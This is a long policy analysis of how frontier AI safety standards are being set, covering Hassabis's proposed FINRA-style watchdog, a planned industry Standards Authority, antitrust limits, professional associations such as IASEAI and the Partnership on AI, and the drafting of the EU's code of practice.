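In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body. It would be modelled on FINRA, which US brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Most of its board would be independent. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them to release a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

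Reports differ on how long before release developers share a model. Axios gives the period as *up to* 30 days, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives it as *at least* 30 days. Under the Axios version, a developer could share a model the day before launch and still comply.

The companies had a practical reason to want settled rules. A month earlier, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to customers the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

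His plan drew an unusual range of support. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposed federal agency, which could block a release from its first day, to the Federal Aviation Administration.

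Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop a version of Hassabis's plan under the SEC, which the White House considered before it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 (Li), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the process stopped after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government took further action.

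Nvidia sells chips to the developers, so it stands to lose if they slow down. Huang has also argued that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no scientific basis. Meta's position is more awkward for the other companies because Meta sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum. This may be one reason the three are planning a new body instead of giving the Forum more power.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

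| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Federal oversight | None |
| Testing | The body tests models itself, with government laboratories helping on national security | Support for tests by third parties; the working group had not decided whether the body should also run its own |
| Other functions | Encouraging developers to publish safety information and fund research | Rules for reporting incidents, details of how to carry out earlier voluntary promises, and certification of auditors |
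| Who is covered | All frontier models, from any country, open or closed | Probably not Meta or many open-model developers at first, unless their models reach the threshold |
| Result of failing | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not settled in public |

The reported plan keeps many of the mechanisms but drops what would have made them compulsory. A company that disliked a result could presumably ignore it or leave, so the Authority would depend on reputation, as the Forum does, unless customers or legislators took its certificates into account.

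The working group was discussing people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden White House; Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached some of these people, and the list is weak evidence of who would accept.

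As of early December 2026, no reliable report had appeared that the Authority had launched. The better-sourced reports describe only a plan, though some news aggregators have described the Authority as already running.

A separate scheme has made more definite progress. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a White House AI accord, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to have an in-house team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls a month later. So Meta and Nvidia will accept auditors they choose themselves. The Authority is supposed to certify such auditors, among other things, but the first of them will probably start work before it exists.

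### The case for developer-run bodies, and the objections

Defenders of these bodies can argue that developers know things outsiders don't. A university could not have assembled the Forum's collections of jailbreaks, because companies would not have handed them over. The general reply is that a committee can hear evidence from people who have no vote. That reply is weaker here, because a developer may disclose a weakness only to others who have as much to lose.

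They can also point to speed, though the record is mixed. The jailbreak scale went from Anthropic's draft to the Forum's version in about four months, while NIST's planned testing standard was still an outline more than ten months after comments on it closed. But the information-sharing agreement took 20 months. Developers seem to move quickly when one of them has a text ready and nobody loses by adopting it. Those conditions are less likely to hold for a rule that could stop a launch.

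Critics object that companies will go easy on themselves. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a paper on the federal version of the plan, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers paid agencies to rate their securities. Kahn collects similar complaints about FINRA.

The usual reply is to give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does and as Hassabis proposes. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because those members' interests can change over time. Even an independent board learns only what its testers are allowed to see. Developers currently decide for each release whether to give outside testers access, under a confidentiality agreement, so they can turn away a tester who was too critical of their last model.

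Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the work. Only non-industry money would pay for writing the standards. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Each company would sign one multi-year agreement covering both its money and its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also wants independent standards and audits, but sees them as an alternative to a regulator under White House control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts voluntary rules as a pragmatic start, provided there is a clear route to compulsory ones and someone independent checks compliance.

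These proposals answer the objection better than a board majority does. But the three companies planning the Authority would have to agree to them, and nobody can make them do so while the federal route is stalled.

The other main objection is that the largest developers will write rules that keep rivals out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. According to Li, some people in the industry expect particular trouble for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

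This could happen without any bad intent if testing has a fixed cost. If a full set of tests costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on testing a model. A company with revenue of $100 million spends 5%, which might be enough to make it give up on frontier models. The large company might benefit from the tests even if it sincerely believes in them.

Supporters of common tests can reply that a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in a small company's model. Openness, if anything, strengthens the case for testing before release, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hassabis expects dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities to reach open models within 18 months. These are good reasons to cover every model above a capability threshold, but they don't justify excluding smaller developers from setting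 that threshold, and they don't rule out charging fees in proportion to revenue. Hassabis's version would give the open-source community a place on the board. Eligibility for membership is still unsettled in the reported plan.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding an organisation, which may not solve the problem. The planned functions include certifying auditors and setting rules for reporting incidents, neither of which the Forum does. But an organisation can formally have these functions for years without refusing anyone a certificate.

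### What competition law allows

Rival companies that meet to agree on rules risk breaking competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, almost automatically, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. EU law has a similar prohibition, and the European Commission views standards more favorably when anyone affected can take part in setting them and adoption is voluntary.

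Sharing a jailbreak so that others can block it is fairly safe under antitrust law, because it helps each company sell a better product. Telling rivals what an unreleased model can do is riskier, since they could use the information to plan their own launches and prices. This probably explains why the Frontier Model Forum restricts its agreement to specific dangers and stresses antitrust compliance. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) asks for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing, which suggests members still find the law uncertain.

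A collective slowdown is the hardest case to defend under antitrust law. If three companies agree not to release models above a certain capability for six months, they are limiting output, and good motives may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and that a private group could not decide it was too dangerous. AI developers would need to distinguish their agreement from that ban, perhaps by arguing that it concerned a specific hazard and left them free to compete on everything else.

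The law also limits how companies may use a standard against a rival. In 1980, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel company could be liable even though the vote had followed the association's rules. If large developers packed a committee to keep open models off the market, they could face the same kind of claim.

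These rules give developers a reason to prefer an accredited committee to a members-only forum. A 2004 law offers some protection to standards organisations that practise openness, balance and consensus. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work before condemning it, and an organisation that has notified the authorities pays only actual damages if it loses, instead of triple damages. Congress had bodies like INCITS in mind. A members-only forum would have difficulty qualifying, and the law does not protect the companies that take part in either kind of body.

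Government supervision can offer more protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to brokers' commissions that the exchange had fixed, because the SEC had the power to review them. A FINRA for AI under the SEC might have claimed similar immunity if Congress had given the SEC real authority over the new body's rules. The Authority as now planned would have no supervisor, so it could not make that claim. Without the federal route, the plan may have lost both its enforcement power and its safest legal basis for the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis wanted.

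### China's AI Industry Alliance

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The nearest Chinese counterpart is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which was founded in 2017 and has a much wider membership, including universities and research institutes as well as companies. The alliance is not fully independent of the state, because its secretariat is run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

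In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the alliance's AI safety commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of frontier systems. Much of this overlaps with what companies had promised at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul text's thresholds or stop rule.

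American developers formed the Forum as a private body and then sought a public authority to back it, so far without success. The Chinese alliance had official backing from the start, which should make its members more willing to comply. That backing also makes the alliance's own influence harder to identify, because a ministry that wanted these promises could have asked the companies for them directly.

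Zhipu AI signed both the Seoul commitments and the alliance's, which offers a rare chance to compare the effects of two sets of commitments on the same company. If it published thresholds because of Seoul and set up a safety team because of the alliance, that would suggest the wording of a commitment matters. If it did only what Chinese regulators already required, there would be little reason to think either set of commitments changed what it did.

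## Case reports: professional associations and mixed coalitions

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum can share their own test results and put into practice whatever they agree on. Professional associations and mixed coalitions have to persuade companies they don't control, or governments that can compel those companies. Instead, they offer expertise, a reputation for independence and a wider range of participants.

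### A new association: IASEAI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) grew out of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, reports that as governments' interest in cooperating faded, a steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell formed in May 2024 to create a "global civil-society voice". It says the association incorporated as a non-profit that November and now has more than 2,000 members.

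The association's organisational affiliates include the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and ICT4Peace, which works on issues including autonomous weapons and joined by invitation. A council develops the association's policies and guides its work on community, research, policy and education. CDAC names five other members of the council's community committee, including people from IBM, the AI company Hugging Face and the Ada Lovelace Institute. None of the five works for a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

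IASEAI appointed CDAC's director to its first council. In older professional associations, members typically elect their representatives, which gives the leaders some claim to speak for the membership. If IASEAI appoints the rest of its council too, its 2,000 members are evidence of interest in the subject but weaker evidence that they all support each of its positions.

The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records the institute's grant of $1.85 million to the association for general support, almost as much as the Frontier Model Forum's total revenue in its 2024 financial year. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its money makes IASEAI less dependent on developers, but a company that dislikes one of IASEAI's papers can point out that a campaigning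 organisation helped to fund the association. The grant does not show that the donor chose IASEAI's positions, since Russell was warning about advanced AI long before the association existed.

IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the governments' AI Action Summit in the same city. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants had to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Developers' staff took part as individuals, including Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, who spoke. In Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, Russell compares humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever and has no safety standards.

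The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, whose demands included global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee's account, says the audience was mainly people already committed to AI safety and that the debate needed to include sceptics of regulation. The Center campaigned for stricter AI rules, so it had no obvious reason to play down the event's reach.

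A second conference took place at UNESCO's Paris headquarters from 24 to 26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) reports more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. CDAC says the first conference drew "thousands" of participants, but the two figures may not be comparable, for example if one includes online viewers, so they don't show that interest fell. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the 2026 meeting stressed an urgent need for international "red lines", which are limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Such limits leave less room for interpretation than a general demand for safety.

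### What governments did about binding standards

IASEAI timed its call to the AI Action Summit, where leaders and officials from over 100 countries met three days later. The earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul had concentrated on safety and invited fewer people. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes how France instead modelled its summit on the United Nations climate conferences and used it to raise investment. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civil uses of AI and creates no legal duties. The United States refused to sign it, as did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit.

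Governments had largely settled the summit's direction before IASEAI's members met, so judging the call by the summit alone would be unfair. Later laws are a better test, at least in principle.

| Government action | Is it binding? | Could IASEAI's call have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 | Yes, and it includes duties for developers of general-purpose models | No, because the Act came first |
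| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | There is little sign of it in the result |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes, for large developers | Possibly, but the law's sponsors and the governor's expert group are much more direct causes |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Yes, from January 2027 | Only through California's law, which New York used as a model |
| US federal law on frontier safety | Congress had passed none by September 2026 | Nothing to explain yet |

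The two state laws also only partly meet the demand for "binding safety standards", because each developer writes the framework that binds it. The phrase would more naturally mean that every developer has to meet the same specification.

If Congress passes such a law, IASEAI will find it hard to claim credit, because a leading developer has asked for one too. OpenAI's *AI policy window*, published in September 2026, calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. In the meantime, it supports four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Congress probably gives more weight to a request from a company that the law would govern than to one from an association of researchers.

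IASEAI and OpenAI may not want the same law, however. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write the main state rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own. A binding federal law could therefore leave the public with less protection than the states would eventually have provided. To identify IASEAI's influence, a researcher would have to find points on which it and OpenAI disagreed and see whose version Congress chose.

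### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI (PAI) in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. By 2020 PAI had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, and it now has 140. Companies and foundations fund it.

A board of directors runs PAI. At the end of 2025 it had 17 members, and an Apple employee chaired it. Five of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum (all but Anthropic) had a director on it, alongside people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Ford Foundation, the Brookings Institution and two universities. Developers could not outvote the other members, but they had enough seats to make sure the board heard their objections.

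The Partnership on AI (PAI) has worked on much more than frontier AI, including jobs, fairness and faked media. Its main contribution on frontier models is guidance on deploying foundation models safely, which it presented for public comment at a London forum in 2023. A steering committee on safety-critical AI shaped the text, with contributions from PAI's wider network. The guidance consists of principles that companies can adapt as models change. This flexibility makes it easier for a mixed group to accept the text, but harder to tell whether a company has followed it.

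There seems to be no public count of the companies that adopted PAI's foundation-model guidance, or of the releases it changed. PAI's framework on synthetic media, from February of the same year, is easier to assess because it launched with named supporters, such as OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC, whose later actions can be compared with what they endorsed. Even a full list of adopters would not show how much influence the foundation-model guidance had, because it appeared in the same year as the first company frameworks and the British government's list of recommended practices. A developer that released a model in stages in 2024 could have been following any of these, or its own commercial judgement.

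In 2021, PAI also responded to NIST's request for information on the AI Risk Management Framework. It cited its own projects as examples, including the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that it had launched in 2020. A separate non-profit took over the database in 2022. The database is one of PAI's clearer achievements because people outside the membership can use it, even if members disagree on other matters.

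### Why Access Now left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It gave three main reasons in its resignation letter: civil society had an increasingly small role in PAI; PAI had not changed its member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically; and members' views differed so radically that PAI's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions.

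The disagreement was sharpest over facial recognition. Access Now wanted an outright ban on using such technologies for mass surveillance. PAI had published an educational resource on the subject but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), PAI's members included the ACLU, which had led campaigns for bans, and Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers.

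Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes, citing Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw, and work on fairness that she thought had influenced how companies handled the subject internally. She would not name the companies in the fairness work. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect and isn't always the best body to take a stance.

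Lyons's answer is reasonable about timing, since two years is short for this field. Her evidence is weaker, because joining a challenge shows only that a company took part, and nobody outside PAI can check a change at an unnamed company. PAI also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. Confidentiality may help companies speak frankly, but it prevents PAI from proving that the conversations achieved anything.

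Access Now's account has limits too. When Access Now joined, it had already argued in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles are only a first step and need binding safeguards. PAI had no power to impose such safeguards, so some disappointment was likely from the start. One resignation among more than 50 civil society members is also a small sample. An ACLU lawyer was on PAI's board in 2025, which suggests that at least one supporter of facial recognition bans still saw some value in taking part.

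The case still fits the theory of consensus well. A member that sells a product prefers no position to one against the product, so it has no reason to give way, and the group takes no position. PAI did oppose the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, where courts use a score to help decide whether to detain someone before trial. This may be because its largest corporate members had less at stake there. A researcher could test this by listing every subject on which PAI considered taking a position, noting which members sold the product in question, and checking whether PAI stayed silent more often when a large member sold it.

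Amazon and Microsoft did change their conduct on facial recognition in June 2020, when both announced temporary moratoriums on selling it to the police during the largest protests in US history. VentureBeat's report doesn't connect these decisions with PAI, and their timing suggests public pressure. PAI's own report on 2020 was much more positive about the year, and in it the acting executive director cited "successes in consensus-building, alignment, and collaboration". The two descriptions could both be accurate if PAI reached agreement mostly on subjects where members had little to lose.

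### PAI's European committee

The Partnership on AI (PAI), which says 25 of its 140 partners have their headquarters in the EU or the UK, has since set up its first regional body, an 18-person European Steering Committee. Three members work for frontier developers (Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). The others come from civil society groups, universities and companies that mostly buy or use AI, such as Mastercard and IKEA. The committee will look at auditing, how companies carry out the EU's code of practice, and a planned PAI framework for monitoring AI agents, which perform tasks with little supervision.

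This membership is more promising for frontier AI than one split simply between companies and charities. A bank that uses an agent to move money has its own reasons to want good monitoring, and a developer may listen to a large customer more readily than to a campaigner. But the committee advises PAI, so its advice would affect safety standards only if it changed a PAI document and that document then changed a regulator's text or a developer's practice.

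Members may also join for reasons unrelated to safety. A lawyer on the committee said that PAI gave his firm "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which he called critical for advising clients. Such reasons are legitimate, and they help to explain why organisations give their time to a body with no powers. But they also make a growing membership poor evidence that PAI influences conduct, because members benefit from knowing about coming rules early whether or not PAI changes them.

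### IEEE and ACM

The IEEE and the ACM are much older than IASEAI and PAI and have far more individual members. Neither asks all its members to approve a text. At the IEEE, a technical committee applies to start a standard, and volunteers in a working group write the draft. A separate group then votes on it. At least 75% of that group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. The drafters respond to comments, any changed text goes back to the voters, and the IEEE's standards board makes the final decision. Participants usually act as individuals, although many have employers with an interest in the outcome.

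The IEEE 7000 series applies this procedure to ethics. Its central standard, IEEE 7000-2021, was published about five years after the project began. It describes how a design team can identify the people a system will affect, find out which of their values are at stake, and turn those values into requirements that engineers can check. A team building a voice assistant for children might start with privacy and arrive at a requirement that the system delete every recording within 24 hours.

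The same method would only partly work for a frontier model. A team could start from the value of protecting the public from biological weapons and derive a requirement that the model refuse certain requests. The standard would help the team record why it chose that requirement and who is responsible for it. It would not specify how to test the model or what failure rate is acceptable, which are the questions developers and their critics mostly argue about.

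ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022, about a year after its publication. An association of individuals thus got its text into a system in which national delegations vote. The adoption is solid evidence that IEEE influenced the text of international standards, but not that companies design better products because of it.

ITU lists the IEEE's work on standards for autonomous and intelligent systems, alongside that of SC 42, among the international efforts under way in July 2025. The entry is too general to show how much of the IEEE's work concerns frontier models or agents, and a standard written for any autonomous machine may do little to limit the dangers of a general-purpose model. INCITS 594202x, by contrast, has frontier AI in its title and scope.

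The ACM mostly produces policy statements. Its policy committees of volunteer experts draft and approve each statement, then publish it in the committee's own name. This takes much less time than an IEEE ballot. In June 2023, for instance, the ACM's US committee published principles for generative AI, including a call to let no high-risk system operate without adequate safeguards. In the first section's terms, this call is a principle rather than a safety standard.

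Other ACM publications do not necessarily state the society's policy. For example, its magazine, Communications of the ACM, reported on a meeting of AI Safety Connect, a series of events for researchers, companies, governments and investors. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has won the ACM's Turing Award, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre spoke there about the hazards of AI agents. The article brings their warnings to a large professional audience but does not commit the ACM to a position.

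### What a meeting can change

All of these bodies hold meetings, and several of them treat convening as one of their main achievements. The International AI Standards Summit in Seoul, on 2 and 3 December 2025, is a useful case because its organisers actually write standards. South Korea's standards agency was the host, and ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint Seoul Statement. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists the statement's four commitments:

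- To include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning a system's effects on people and institutions as well as its technical performance.
- To understand better how standards and human rights affect each other.
- To strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards.
- To work with companies and governments on building AI skills and capacity.

None of the four refers to frontier models or dangerous capabilities. ISO announced the statement at nine o'clock on the first morning in Seoul, so the organisers must have settled the wording beforehand, and the discussions there could not have changed it. Preparing for a summit can lead organisations to agree, because nobody wants to arrive without a text. If that happened here, the agreement resulted from the deadline, and the 300 participants had little to do with it.

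A meeting can still have effects that its closing statement doesn't record. People may learn of a draft early enough to comment on it, discover that another committee is writing the same standard, or meet somebody they later ask for help. These benefits seem especially likely when regulators meet standards writers. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* says that AI governance rules and technical standards too often develop in parallel, and describes a 2025 roundtable of 100 leaders on this problem.

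Counting new standards, though simple, would be a misleading way to measure the Seoul summit's effect. A year before the summit, SC 42 had already published 33 standards and had over 30 more in development, according to ANSI's *US launches international ai safety network with global partners* (2024). If the total rose to 45 in 2026, the extra 12 could all have come from work that began before the summit.

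New projects are a better measure, because someone has to propose them and define their scope. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reports that the three organisations planned to draft standards on storing sensitive data and to look at deepfakes, misinformation and election interference. A researcher could check when each project began, whether its scope includes effects on people, and whether proposals from before the summit mentioned such effects as often.

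Another test is whether countries that attended later join the committee. People from 65 countries attended, while SC 42 had 48 participating members in ITU's 2025 count. If that number hadn't changed, at least 17 of the countries in Seoul had no vote on the committee. It would be encouraging if, for example, six of those 17 joined within two years, compared with three of 30 similar countries that sent nobody. However, a country already thinking of joining is also more likely to send someone to a summit.

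An organiser could avoid this problem by awarding travel grants by lottery. If 40 people without funding applied for 20 grants, the organiser could draw the winners at random and compare the two groups a year later. If 10 of the winners and four of the others were active on a committee by then, the grants would probably have made a difference. A lottery would also be a fair way to share out the money, so it should be easier to defend than most experiments in this field.

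The influence of the April 2025 gathering of AI safety researchers in Singapore is easier to trace than that of the Seoul summit. The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025) reports that the experts agreed on the main areas of work needed to contain dangers such as loss of human control, and published them on 8 May. The organiser, Max Tegmark, said the mood was "exactly the opposite of Paris". Their document, the Singapore Consensus, was still in use in February 2026. The Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Singapore's minister Josephine Teo called for an update to it that month at a meeting of ministers and officials.

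This is some evidence that a meeting can produce a text that officials go on using. The evidence would be stronger if the minister had come from another country, since a government has an obvious reason to promote a document named after its capital. The document also sets priorities for research, and agreeing on these required little of the participants, since none of them had to accept a test that might delay a product.

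### Independence, access and agreement

A body that wants to shape frontier safety standards needs trust from outsiders, information from developers, and agreement among its own members on a text. The bodies above differ considerably in how easily they can get each of these.

| Body | Independence from developers | Access to company information | Ability to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASEAI | High, though it has relied on a campaigning donor | Low, beyond what individual employees may share | High on general demands, because most participants already share the aim |
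| PAI | Moderate: developers are members and directors, but so are their critics | Potentially good, but it has no visible power to require disclosure | Low where a position would hurt a member's business |
| IEEE | Moderate: people act as individuals, but many work for affected companies | Whatever participants know and may reveal | Good but slow, because a vote can settle a dispute |
| ACM policy committees | Fairly high | Low | High, because a small group of experts approves the text |

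The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite strengths to IASEAI, since its members can exchange jailbreaks in confidence but outsiders have little reason to trust its account of them. PAI ought to combine the advantages of both, but every interest it adds is another possible objector. If each active member independently had a 5% chance of blocking a proposal, a body with six active members would adopt 74% of its proposals, while one with 20 would adopt 36%. Real objections are not fully independent, because companies that sell the same product tend to object together, but larger bodies would still adopt fewer proposals.

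A mixed coalition could avoid some of this by publishing its disagreements. On facial recognition, PAI might have issued a paper stating which members wanted a ban, which opposed one, and what evidence would change their minds. Regulators would have learned more from that than from a neutral guide. But companies might have been less willing to take part, and PAI needs their participation to get the access that distinguishes it from a campaign group.

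The bodies also overlap more than the table shows. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute is on both IASEAI's council and PAI's European committee. The Future of Life Institute gave IASEAI its grant and has a seat on the same PAI committee, and its president, Tegmark, organised the Singapore meeting. IBM, a founder of PAI, employs another member of IASEAI's council. People who know one another can coordinate more easily, which may well make all of these bodies more effective. But a regulator who receives the same recommendation from IASEAI, PAI and the Singapore group should not count it as three independent opinions. If the recommendation later appears in an official text, researchers will struggle to tell which body got it included.

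## Case reports: standards that the law gives force to

A developer can ignore a paper from IASEAI or the Partnership on AI with few consequences, but it has more reason to follow a standard with legal backing. The EU has given AI standards this backing in two ways. California and Illinois have given private firms a role in checking developers, and Australia plans a new regulator.

The EU's two routes are easy to confuse because both belong to the AI Act. The Act began as a law about risky uses of AI, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The two sets of rules rely on different kinds of text.

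| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General-purpose models, with a safety chapter for the most capable | High-risk systems, such as software that marks exams |
| Who writes it | Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office | JTC 21, the committee of CEN and CENELEC |
| Who accepts it | The Commission and the member states | The Commission, by citing it in the Official Journal |
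| What a company gains | A recognised way to show that it complies | A presumption of conformity |
| When the duties start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

A developer that releases a frontier model in Europe needs the Code, while a company that builds an exam-marking tool on that model needs the harmonised standards. The Act also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and developers may rely on the Code only until such a standard exists. The people who shaped the Code may therefore have shaped the starting point for that standard.

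### How thirteen experts wrote the Code

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, defended this choice at a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). Lawmakers wanted rules that could keep up with the technology, so they left the details to a code instead of writing every safeguard into the Act.

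The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code of practice. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi, who led the Oxford comparison of company frameworks with older risk standards, and Markus Anderljung, one of the researchers who commented on NIST's misuse guidelines. Vice-chairs help write the text, so they have more direct influence on it than researchers who send suggestions to an agency.

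Work began at the end of September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and after each one participants sent written comments and discussed the text in working group meetings. The model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. No participant had a vote, so the chairs decided which comments to accept. This made drafting faster than under the INCITS procedure, but participants had no formal way to block the text.

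The Code was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late (Jackson 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). That is a short delay for this field. One likely reason is that the Act let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August, so a company that disliked the draft could not count on avoiding rules by stalling. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a deadline solves this problem of stalling.

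### Outside testers and the list of risks

Two safety provisions caused much of the argument. The first was a requirement that developers let outsiders evaluate a model before release. The November draft called for independent expert testing, and the March draft kept outside assessment as a general duty. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include several large American technology companies, complained that the assessments were burdensome. Groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as The Future Society, wanted to keep them because without them a developer would be the only judge of its own model.

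The final Code requires developers to use independent evaluators as well as internal tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal at first because few organisations can do this work. It should matter less as more qualified evaluators become available, provided that somebody checks how hard the developer looked.

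The other dispute was about which risks every developer must assess. The November draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The March draft moved it to a list of further risks that developers could consider. Civil society groups objected, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission, saying that the drafters were narrowing a text that elected representatives had agreed on.

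The final version names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to that list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The critics therefore recovered part of what they had lost in March.

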